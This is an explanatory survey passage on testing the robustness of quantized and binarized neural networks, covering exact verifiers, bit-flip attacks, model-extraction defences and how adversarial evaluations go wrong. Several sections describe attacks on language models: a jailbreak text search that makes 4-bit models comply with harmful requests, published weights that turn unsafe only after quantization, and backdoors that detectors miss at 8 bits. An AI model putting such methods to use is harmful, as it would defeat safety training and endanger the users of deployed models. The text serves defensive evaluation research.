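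On 40 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, lowering the thresholds cut the average solving time from 206 to 0.009 seconds. It also raised accuracy under PGD from 15.32% to 24.69%, but clean accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%.

The table shows results for the larger of their two convolutional networks. All values are percentages except the times. The last two columns give another group's earlier results for full-precision networks of the same architecture.

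| Data and limit | Clean | PGD | Verified | Seconds per image | Verified, full precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46 | 95.47 | 91.68 | 0.11 | 95.6 | 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36 | 87.90 | 77.59 | 0.12 | 59.6 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35 | 38.22 | 30.49 | 0.18 | 41.4 | 366 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00 | 26.41 | 22.55 | 0.18 | 19.8 | 422 |

Verified accuracy is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and that the solver has proved to have no adversarial example. No check of the binarized networks timed out, so their verified accuracy is exact. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for 10.31% of the MNIST images at 0.3 and for 3.86% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

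The binarized network has higher verified accuracy in two rows, but this may be due to timeouts. The full-precision verifier timed out on 24.1% of the MNIST images at 0.3 and on 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and these images count as unverified. The full-precision networks' true accuracy could therefore be as high as 83.7% and 25.2%. In the other two rows, the full-precision network is clearly more robust. The results show that binarized networks are much faster to verify, but not that they are more robust.

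Exact answers can also show how misleading a stand-in gradient is. Jia and Rinard trained their larger network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several stand-ins for the sign function. With the usual one, which passes the gradient only for values between −1 and 1, accuracy was 22.79% under PGD but 11.13% when verified. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

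Next, they used a slope of 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the value entering the sign function, and reset α in every training epoch to the value that made PGD strongest. Accuracy under PGD rose by 1.9 points to 24.69%, while verified accuracy rose by almost 9 points to 20.08%, so an evaluation using only PGD would have missed most of the improvement. Training on adversarial examples that the solver found raised verified accuracy further, to the 22.55% in the table.

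The same solver can attack an ensemble without averaging gradients. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks and rejected any input on which the networks disagreed, so an attacker had to make both give the same wrong answer. At a limit of 0.3, an attack could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 33.58% and 22.41% for the networks separately. An attacker could still force the ensemble to reject inputs.

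Others have extended exact verification to different kinds of binarized network. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles networks that mix binarized and ordinary layers. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) verifies an aircraft collision-avoidance controller as well as MNIST classifiers.

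### Checking the solver and counting adversarial examples

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but if a solver reports that none exists, the tester has to trust the solver. Yang and colleagues' solver therefore writes out a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. Of 960 benchmark problems, 125 had no adversarial example, and the checker confirmed 124 of those within the time limit. The solver is also about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's. During development, the proof checking exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

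They also estimate how many adversarial examples an image has, since a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish an image with one from an image with millions. Their program adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining examples, until few enough are left to list. If five are left after 20 constraints, the estimate is 5 × 2²⁰, or about 5.2 million. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 problems.

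### Proofs that fail after rounding

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that even with more than one bit, it is unsafe to verify the full-precision network and then round it. They trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits, and checked each version exactly, including its integer arithmetic. They then compared the answers with those of a verifier that treats the network's numbers as real numbers. All the checks finished for 244 images, with limits of 1 or 2 pixel levels.

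At 6 bits, 25.0% of the images were robust according to the real-number proof but not in the rounded network. This share fell to 6.6% at 7 bits, 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4%, or a single image, at 10 bits.

The 6-bit figure overstates the security risk, because most of the failures it counts happen without an attack. The rounded network classified only 73.4% of the images correctly without any attack, and 69.7% were robust, so at most 3.7% were correctly classified but open to attack. The other failures, at least 21.3% of all images, were ordinary mistakes caused by rounding, which a proof about the original network doesn't rule out either.

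More bits don't always make a particular decision safer. Suppose a network picks class A when a value is above 0.3, and the exact value is 0.3125. Rounded to one, two and three fractional bits (the nearest half, quarter and eighth), with ties rounded up, the value becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, so the network picks class A with one or three bits but not with two. Giacobbe and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their classifier, where some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

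They also measured how often repeated FGSM, a gradient attack, misses adversarial examples that exist. At 7 bits, about 13 correctly classified images had adversarial examples, and the attack found none for four of them. At 10 bits, it found one for every such image. This fits the idea that the straight-through estimator works better on finer grids, but the numbers of images are very small.

Exact checks were slow, taking a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. Checking a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons took a median of more than three and a half hours at 6 bits, and every check timed out at 7 bits.

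### Training a network to be provable

Interval bound propagation is much faster because it tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, and its first input lies between 3 and 5 and its second between 1 and 3. Its weighted sum must lie between 2·3 − 3 = 3 and 2·5 − 1 = 9. If the network then divides by 4 and rounds down, the result lies between 0 and 2. Only the two ends need to be rounded, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the network is robust at that image.

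The bounds can be far too wide, because they treat each input as if it could vary independently. If x lies between 0 and 1, they put x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) therefore trained 8-bit networks to have bounds narrow enough for a proof, using a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. If the bounds were still inconclusive for an image, their verifier ran PGD, then split the range of inputs in two and repeated the process on the smaller ranges. Quantized inputs have only finitely many values, so this must eventually give an answer, but they stopped it after 20 seconds per image.

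These figures are certified accuracies in percent, with limits in pixel levels. The earlier verifier comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which also proves that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones.

| Data and method | Clean | Limit 1 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
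| MNIST, earlier verifier | 97.1 | 99 | 53 |
| MNIST, interval training | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, earlier verifier | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval training | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

(The earlier 99% is higher than the clean accuracy because it covers only some of the test images.)

Training accounts for most of the gain. On Fashion-MNIST at a limit of 4, bounds and PGD without splitting left 19.23% of images undecided, and splitting reduced this only to 18.51%. The 59.8% is therefore a lower bound, and the true accuracy could be as high as 78.3%. These limits are also small compared with Jia and Rinard's limit of 0.3 on MNIST, which is about 76 pixel levels.

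The method failed on CIFAR-10. One network classified 83.1% of clean images correctly, but the verifier could certify none of them at a limit of 1. Another had a certified accuracy of 28.4% at that limit but a clean accuracy of only 30.0%. Lechner and colleagues found that the interval bounds often reached the ends of the 8-bit range, where the activation is flat and the training gradient becomes zero.

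### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Yang and colleagues write that combinatorial methods mostly work only on networks with hundreds of neurons, although Jia and Rinard's solver can handle thousands. Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network has about 62,000 neurons, going by its layer sizes. Most of its weights are zero, so how a network was trained matters as much as its size.

Much of the work from 2026 uses smaller networks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the one Giacobbe and colleagues verified. Its method is meant for Ising machines, special hardware that searches over many binary variables at once. The method could help with multi-bit rounding, because it describes an activation with 256 levels using 8 binary variables instead of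 the usual 256. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also adapts the problem to such hardware and tests it on MNIST, while *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses two-class networks.

For comparison, *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier not specific to quantized networks, proved robustness for eight of nine images on a network with 34,688 neurons, but only against changes to at most three pixels.

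### The dispute over CLEVER

When an exact check is too slow, a tester may use a score such as CLEVER, which Gupta and Ajanthan computed for their binarized networks. CLEVER measures the gradient at random points around an image to estimate the steepest slope nearby, then divides the correct class's lead by that slope. If the lead is 2 and the slope is at most 4, no change smaller than 0.5 could close the gap. But if the true slope is steeper than the estimate, an adversarial example could be closer.

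Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how rounding can exploit this. Put a staircase in front of an undefended network:

h(x) = ceil(255·x) / 255

The staircase barely changes the image, so the network remains about as easy to fool as before. But the slope is zero at almost every random point, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, as if its output were constant.

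CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER therefore only estimates a bound and doesn't prove one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a white-box tool for people who know how their network works and can therefore use BPDA to skip the rounding step on the backward pass. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with its inputs reduced to 3 bits per colour. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

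They also compute the score from logits, so rescaling the logits changes the lead and the slope by the same factor and should leave the score the same. Gupta and Ajanthan's scores did change with the scale, which suggests they used probabilities instead.

The reply handles the staircase-shaped rounding if the tester knows about it, but BPDA measures the slope of the network behind the rounding and ignores the jumps. With 3 bits, raising a pixel value from 31 to 32 changes the network's input by 32 levels, so the score could greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An exact verifier would include these jumps in its constraints.

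## Applying the same test to language models, flipped bits and copied models

Researchers have also claimed that low precision makes language models less sensitive to altered prompts, protects stored weights from corruption and makes networks harder to copy. These attacks do not rely on small changes to pixels, so a perturbation limit such as 8/255 does not describe what the attacker may do. A tester can still ask how an attacker who knew the model was quantized would change the attack, and whether anyone has tried it.

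### Altered prompts for code-writing models

*Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve code-writing language models with their quantized versions. The models came from four families (LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder) and had between 350 million and 33 billion parameters. The quantized versions used 8 or 4 bits, though the paper does not give the bit width for its main comparison. The researchers altered each prompt by capitalizing up to five random letters, replacing some words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, and measured how many fewer programming problems each model then solved on its first attempt.

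Of 126 comparisons, the quantized model lost less than the original in 65 (51.59%), the original lost less in 54 (42.86%), and seven were ties. (The paper's conclusion gives the first figure as 59.72%, which doesn't match its results.) If each of the 119 decided comparisons were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the comparisons overlap, since two of the four problem sets are versions of the other two with more tests. Quantization also had opposite effects on two models of similar size, consistently helping the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and hurting the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

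Some of the largest differences may come from very few problems. When words were replaced with synonyms, one CodeGen model lost six times as much accuracy as its quantized version, but the test set had only 164 problems, so the original could have failed six more problems and the quantized version one more.

Fang and colleagues chose these changes at random, without optimizing them against either model, although they call them adversarial attacks. One back-translation also changed the meaning of the task, turning "any none value" into "no value". An informed attacker would try many changes of the same kind on the quantized model and keep the most damaging one, which requires only the model's answers. A fair comparison would give each version the same number of tries. Fang and colleagues did not do this, so their results measure sensitivity to typical rewording and provide little evidence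 about resistance to an attacker.

Their second experiment, which added random noise to the weights, gave clearer evidence for quantization. At noise levels of 0.003 and above, most quantized models kept working better than the originals. But the researchers added noise only to "gradient-related parameters", and PyTorch, the software they used, does not compute gradients for integers. If the quantized weights were integers, as they normally are in this kind of model, the noise may have reached only the parts still in floating point, and that alone could explain why the quantized models did better.

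### Attacks tuned to a quantized language model

Many 4-bit language models round only their weights, which leaves the input gradients usable. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey from July 2026, states that gradients appear to vanish in heavily quantized networks, but that applies only if the activations are rounded too. The survey recommends EOT to get around this, but ordinary rounding has no randomness to average over, so a straight-through estimator would be the more natural choice.

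The survey adds that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized models than against full-precision ones. The image experiments described earlier, including those with patches, mostly found the reverse.

Text attacks may also depend less on exact gradients than image attacks do. An attacker has to replace whole words rather than adjust them slightly, so gradient-guided searches use the gradient to pick promising replacements, then run the model to see which work best. If rounding makes the gradient slightly wrong, running the model can correct many of the errors.

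In November 2026, *Jagged Robustness* described an attack of this kind on language models with 4-bit weights. It searches for a single piece of text that, when added to many different harmful requests, makes the quantized model comply while the full-precision model still refuses. The search rewards both outcomes. Earlier attacks that exploited quantization required the attacker to tamper with the published weights, but this one changes only the input.

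The attack is tuned to the quantized model, but it tests something narrower than robustness because it succeeds only if the original model refuses. Text that makes both models comply would count as a failure, even though it defeats the quantized model too. To find out whether quantization protects a model, a tester should drop that requirement, optimize a separate attack against each version, and give both attacks the same budget.

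### Weights that misbehave only after rounding

An attacker can also publish a model that behaves normally in full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended this attack from simple rounding rules to GGUF, a popular file format whose quantization methods choose the rounded values by optimization. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), the attack's success rate on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 96.15% after quantization, compared with 4.81% for the original model. Before quantization, the tampered models looked about as safe as untampered ones, so a safety test on the full-precision version would miss the problem.

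Quantization can also interfere with tools that look for hidden behaviour. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) trained image classifiers with a backdoor, so that a small pattern makes the network choose the attacker's class, and ran five detectors on two datasets. The detectors found the backdoor in two of ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, though the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

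Masked gradients may explain part of that drop. One of the detectors, Neural Cleanse, uses optimization to search for the backdoor pattern, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. The 8-bit networks used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which does not support backpropagation. The 4-bit versions only simulated rounding in floating point, which lets gradients through, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the 4-bit traffic-sign classifier. Running the search on a simulated 8-bit network would test this explanation.

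### Why binary weights seemed safe from flipped bits

Some attackers corrupt the weights in memory instead of changing the input. In one method, Rowhammer, they read the same row of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. They can flip only a few bits, so they look for the most damaging ones. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) reports that flipping 13 of the 93 million weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 reduced it to random guessing.

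The most damaging flips usually change a weight's top bit. In the standard 8-bit format, 3 is 00000011. Flipping the first bit gives 10000011, which is −125, a change of 128 steps. *ZeBRA* (2021) explains that attacks tend to choose flips like this, which turn small weights into very large ones. A binary weight can only change between +1 and −1. In a neuron with 512 binary inputs and weights, one flipped weight changes the sum by 2, and the sum can range from −512 to 512.

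A formula in a later attack paper, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, gives a rough idea of the difference. For a trained network, they estimate that changing one weight by Δ raises the loss by

½ · H · Δ²

where H measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. Suppose that each binary weight is as large as 20 steps of the 8-bit format. Changing its sign moves it by 40 steps, compared with 128 for a top-bit flip. If H is the same, the top-bit flip does about ten times as much damage, since (128/40)² is about 10.

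He and colleagues therefore proposed training networks with binary weights, or with a milder method called piece-wise clustering, which pulls positive weights towards one value and negative weights towards another so that few remain near zero. With these defences, the same attack needed 19.3 times as many flips on a ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on a VGG-11 to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11%. Binarization usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and in 2021 Rakin and colleagues published RA-BNN, a training method meant to make binary networks both accurate and resistant to flips.

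Those multiples apply to one attack, which aims only to reduce accuracy on all inputs. *Aegis* (2023) cites a practical limit of 24 flips from a study of Rowhammer on cloud platforms, and allows 50 in its own tests. An attack that took 13 flips would need about 250 after a 19.3-fold increase, far more than either limit.

### What informed attackers achieved

The first adaptation changed the attack's goal. *T-BFA* (2020) makes a network misclassify chosen inputs as a chosen class, without necessarily ruining its overall accuracy. It still succeeded more than 97% of the time with at most tens of flips, although it needed about twice as many flips on a network with piece-wise clustering and five times as many on a binary one. Binarization helped, but far less than the earlier multiples suggested. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reached 100% success against piece-wise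 clustering, again with more flips than on an undefended network.

Galil and colleagues found a way to choose the flips with much less computation. Their attack needs no data and doesn't run the network. It ranks the weights in the first ten layers by size and changes the signs of the largest, with at most one change in each convolutional filter. Early layers make good targets because every later layer processes their errors. Flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits had little effect on many of the networks they tested.

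They tried the attack on a binarized ResNet-18 trained with the RA-BNN recipe. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy the network lost, next to their result for an ordinary full-precision ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Flips | Binarized | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 12.90 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 60.71 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 90.35 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 96.50 | 70.6 |

The binarized network did better for the first two flips and much worse after that. Ten flips are also well within the limit of 24. Galil and colleagues do not name the binarized network's dataset, but it is probably not CIFAR-10, because random guessing on CIFAR-10 would preserve more than 3.5% of the original accuracy.

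It is unclear from this result where the flips landed. If all the weights in a layer are −1 or +1, they have the same magnitude, so ranking them by size achieves nothing. The attack may have found layers that the network kept in higher precision, or scaling factors may have made some binary weights more important than others. If the first explanation is right, the weakness comes from the layers that weren't binarized. A tester should list every stored number that isn't binary, including scaling factors and normalization settings, and let the attacker flip bits in those too.

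Binary networks did stop one realistic attack. The Rowhammer attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) can flip at most one bit in each memory page a model occupies. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages, the weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 fill about 2,800 pages, while a fully binary version would fill about 350. The binary network in that study occupied too few pages to allow enough flips for a backdoor. Piece-wise clustering doesn't make the model smaller, and it did not stop the attack. The protection came from the model's small size, so it might not hold against a method that can flip several bits in a page.

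An attacker can also flip bits in the compiled program that runs the network instead of in the weights. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), this attack took 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights, and it worked equally well whether or not the model was quantized. Anyone claiming that binary weights resist bit flips should therefore state whether the attacker can also reach the program.

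For language models, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that quantization makes bit flips more dangerous, because one flip can change a 4-bit weight by half or reverse its sign, while a flip in the fraction of a 32-bit number barely matters. This comparison leaves out the worst flips in full precision, which are in the exponent, where flipping the top bit can multiply or divide the number enormously. Galil and colleagues reduced three language models to 0% accuracy on 50 maths questions with one such flip each. Quantization might limit the damage, because flipping one bit of a 4-bit integer moves it by at most eight steps, but Galil and colleagues left the equivalent test on quantized models to future work.

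The exact methods from the previous section can also be used to check such claims. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) defines an attack as a list of bits to flip in particular weights. There are finitely many attacks with a given number of flips, so a defender could try to prove with a verifier that none of them succeeds, instead of counting how many flips one search needed.

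### Training a quantized network to resist copying

In a model extraction attack, the attacker trains a copy of a network on its answers, either for the copy's own value or to use it as a substitute in a transfer attack. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, proposed a defence that makes the answers less informative. They start from a trained full-precision network and train its quantized version with the loss

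L = cross-entropy − α · KL(quantized ‖ original)

The first term rewards correct labels. KL measures how far the two networks' probabilities differ, and because of the minus sign, training increases that difference. The factor α sets the weight of the difference relative to accuracy.

Suppose the original network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the defended one gives 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. Both rank the first class highest, but a copy trained on the defended network's outputs learns a resemblance to the second class that is absent from the original's outputs. The absolute differences add up to 0.5. Khaled and colleagues kept this total below 0.6 when comparing their defended network with an ordinary quantized one.

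The DivQAT paper tests the defence on ResNet-18 networks for four image datasets, using three attacks. KnockoffNets sends the model up to 50,000 publicly available images, while DFME and MAZE generate their own images and send 20 million. Each cell below gives the error rate in percent, first with ordinary quantization-aware training and then with DivQAT.

| Data | Defended network | Copy by KnockoffNets | Copy by DFME | Copy by MAZE |
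|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.52 → 20.03 | 20.40 → 23.52 | 48.74 → 69.40 | 82.97 → 90.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.33 → 42.38 | 58.52 → 65.29 | 86.02 → 95.69 | 97.84 → 98.20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 7.23 → 6.88 | 50.18 → 52.03 | 34.87 → 64.76 | 83.95 → 93.25 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.78 → 9.28 | 9.22 → 20.97 | 6.64 → 84.06 | 6.56 → 92.24 |

DivQAT's most impressive gains are against DFME and MAZE, but MAZE's results varied widely even without a defence. On SVHN, its copy had an error rate of 6.56% when the target used quantization-aware training and 49.90% when the target was rounded after training, although the two targets were almost equally accurate. Repeated runs would show how much of the 92.24% is due to DivQAT.

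KnockoffNets usually made the best copies, and the defence was much less effective against it. On CIFAR-10, DivQAT raised the copy's error by 3.12 points but raised the defended network's error by more, 4.51 points. Khaled and colleagues report that the owner loses at most 3.66 points of accuracy, but they compare DivQAT with the full-precision network. Compared with ordinary quantization, the loss reaches 6.05 points on CIFAR-100.

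A simpler defence called Deception, which adds noise to the output probabilities without changing the training, did about as well against KnockoffNets. On CIFAR-100 it raised the copy's error to 65.28%, almost the same as DivQAT did, while the owner's error stayed at 36.35%. The best argument for DivQAT is that adding it to Deception raised the copy's error by a further 2.13 to 7.65 points across the four datasets, and never raised the owner's by more than 0.69 points.

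None of the three attacks was adapted to DivQAT. All of them train on the output probabilities, which the defence distorts. An informed attacker could keep only the most likely class from each answer. Khaled and colleagues concede that the defence might not work against attackers who don't rely on probabilities, but they did not test one. Huckelberry and colleagues' attack on a microcontroller used only labels, which suggests that labels can be enough to copy a model, at least an undefended one.

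The easiest adaptive test would be to rerun KnockoffNets on the same images using labels alone. A tester could also build adversarial examples on the copy and try them on the defended network. Khaled and colleagues argue that preventing extraction makes such attacks harder, but they measured only the copy's errors and how often it disagreed with the defended network. Their copy under DivQAT classified 76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which might still be accurate enough to produce adversarial examples that work on the defended network.

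## Checking the attack itself and reporting the result

Most of the faulty evaluations described so far made a defence look stronger than it was. An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is if it changes the input by more than the limit allows or runs against a different model from the one in use. A tester therefore has to check the attack as carefully as the defence.

### A limit that grew with every round

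The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which does not involve quantization, feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions into a network and combines predictions from several of its layers. The first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reported that an attack reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero with pixel changes of at most 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the changes had reached as much as 160/255, twenty times the limit.

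The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code clipped each pixel value to within 8 levels of its value in the image that round started from. But every new round started from the previous round's output and treated that as the original. A pixel value of 50 could therefore reach 58 after one round, 66 after two and 210 after twenty. A check of the 8-level limit inside the PGD function would have passed every time. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error by writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the total change, and getting different results.

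With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. But this was a much stronger version of the network than the attackers had used, so the bug doesn't explain the whole difference. The attackers' corrected report gives a cleaner comparison, in percent at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
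| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a simplified network, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more draws, another loss and other tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| A second team's attack | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Best of both | 10.9 | 13.6 |

(The simplified network takes a plain average of the layers' predictions, in place of an unusual rule that masked the gradients.)

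The first report wrongly put accuracy near zero, but the defence still lost most of its apparent robustness. An equally small error can make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini's *yet another broken defense* describes such a bug in evaluation code, where changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%.

Fort also objects that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see. A lecture audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and that an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes. A sample of the successful attacks is still worth checking by eye, because a classifier that agrees with people about an altered image has arguably not made a mistake.

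### Checks on the attack

The corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a second, standalone script compares them with the original data and runs them through the original defence. This check would have caught the bug because the second script doesn't track rounds. It also allows attacks to exceed the limit temporarily, which is legitimate because only the final image counts. The second team's attack, for example, deliberately starts with three times the permitted change and shrinks it in stages.

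For a quantized model, the saved inputs should be the integers that the device will receive. A device that takes 8-bit images cannot receive a pixel value of 107.6, so the tester has to round first, then measure the change, then classify. If the limit is 8/255, rounding can't push a change over it. But many papers write the limit as 0.03, which is 7.65 levels, and a change of 7.65 rounds to 8, which is over the limit. Rounding towards the original image avoids this. Rounding can also undo an attack, especially one that looks for the smallest change that works, because it erases any change of less than half a level.

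The same attack should bring an undefended network close to 0% accuracy, as ordinary PGD easily does at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If it doesn't, the perturbation limit may be very small, or the attack may be broken. Running the attack again without the limit shows which. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a version of repeated FGSM with momentum left one ballot classifier with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value, so the attack was at fault. The binarization test described earlier similarly checks the attack on the defended network. The attack that the ensemble's designers had relied on solved only 60% of the test's cases, when 95% was required.

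A plot of accuracy against the number of steps should level off before the attack stops. For a random defence, the tester should also plot accuracy against the number of draws averaged at each step. On the ensemble defence, more draws strengthened the attack up to about 100 and made no consistent difference after that. A flat curve shows only that more steps or draws of the same attack won't help. In the table above, plain PGD left accuracy at 54.0% on CIFAR-10 after 500 steps, and attacking a simplified network instead lowered it to 32.6%.

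Finally, the tester should run the saved inputs on the real hardware and count only the attacks that still succeed there. The tester should also run clean images through the same script. If accuracy on these images is below the published figure, the tester may have scaled the inputs wrongly or loaded the wrong weights. Without this check, the tester would blame the defence for those errors.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

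Suppose a tester runs two attacks on ten inputs. The table shows whether the network's answer was still right after each attack.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Attack B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

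Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but a real attacker can try both. Only inputs 4 and 5 survive both, so the accuracy under attack is 20%.

The average of the two attacks is 50%, which doesn't describe any attacker. If the tester adds a third attack that never works, the average rises to 67% while the number of safe inputs stays at two. A defender can therefore raise the average by running ineffective attacks, and EMPIR's headline figure had this weakness. Reporting the single most damaging attack is better, but here it would still give 50%. Two attacks that each leave 50% of inputs safe could together leave anything from 0% to 50% safe, so readers can't work out the right figure from the separate ones, and the tester has to keep the result for every input.

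On the ensemble defence, combining the attacks made little difference. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.3% and 13.8% under the separate attacks and 10.9% under both together, so the attacks failed on almost the same images. This is mild evidence that the remaining images are hard to attack. But with only 100 images, a measured accuracy of 14% is compatible with a true value from about 9% to 22%.

With a random defence, such as random precision switching, some of the worst results are lucky draws for the attacker. The tester should choose the best attack for each input using one set of draws, then score it on new ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that use web shops, takes the worst of three attacks on each page and scores it on fresh noise. JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it, but only 8.3% under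 this scoring. The interval is wide, from 1.7% to 16.7%, because there were only 60 pages.

The researchers who attacked the ensemble defence also included images that the network had misclassified before the attack. Because the noise is random, the network might classify such an image correctly on the next draw, so leaving the image out or counting it as permanently wrong would bias the result.

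### Lessons from thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and weakened all of them using known techniques. They read each paper for reasons why the defence might fail, and then read its code. Next they built a loss that gradient descent could optimize, ran the attack, and used what went wrong to improve the attack.

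Their main advice is to keep attacks simple. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complexity only when something simpler had failed, because a simple attack is easier to debug. The error with the 8/255 limit, for example, came from stacking several rounds of an attack. They also grouped their methods into six lessons. The middle column counts the defences that illustrate each lesson, and the last column applies the lesson to low precision.

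| Lesson | Defences | With low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including preprocessing | 7 | Keep every rounding step on the forward pass |
| Find the component that matters and target it | 6 | Test the rounding, the activation function and the logit scale separately |
| Change the objective if another is easier | 6 | Try a targeted attack on each wrong class |
| Make sure a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 | Check the loss against how an ensemble really votes |
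| Try different ways to optimize the loss | 5 | Add SPSA or Square |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | 3 | Fix saturated logits before training |

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. This extra check takes little effort, and the designers have the strongest motive to find a mistake in the attack, as Fort did.

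None of the lessons that Tramèr and colleagues draw applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences they studied. They conclude that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AI agents as attackers

Two of the same researchers later helped test that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from published research code, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

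The agent works in four steps, much as a person would. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to see whether the gradient is useful, and extends the attack to PGD. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on research code completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In half of the 40 failures, the agent never got the defence running. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, but this doesn't show how secure those defences are.

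The failures at the next two steps matter more for quantized defences, because the agents were handling operations without a useful derivative. One agent gave such an operation an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that PGD could follow without reaching a successful attack, the agent never found the right fix.

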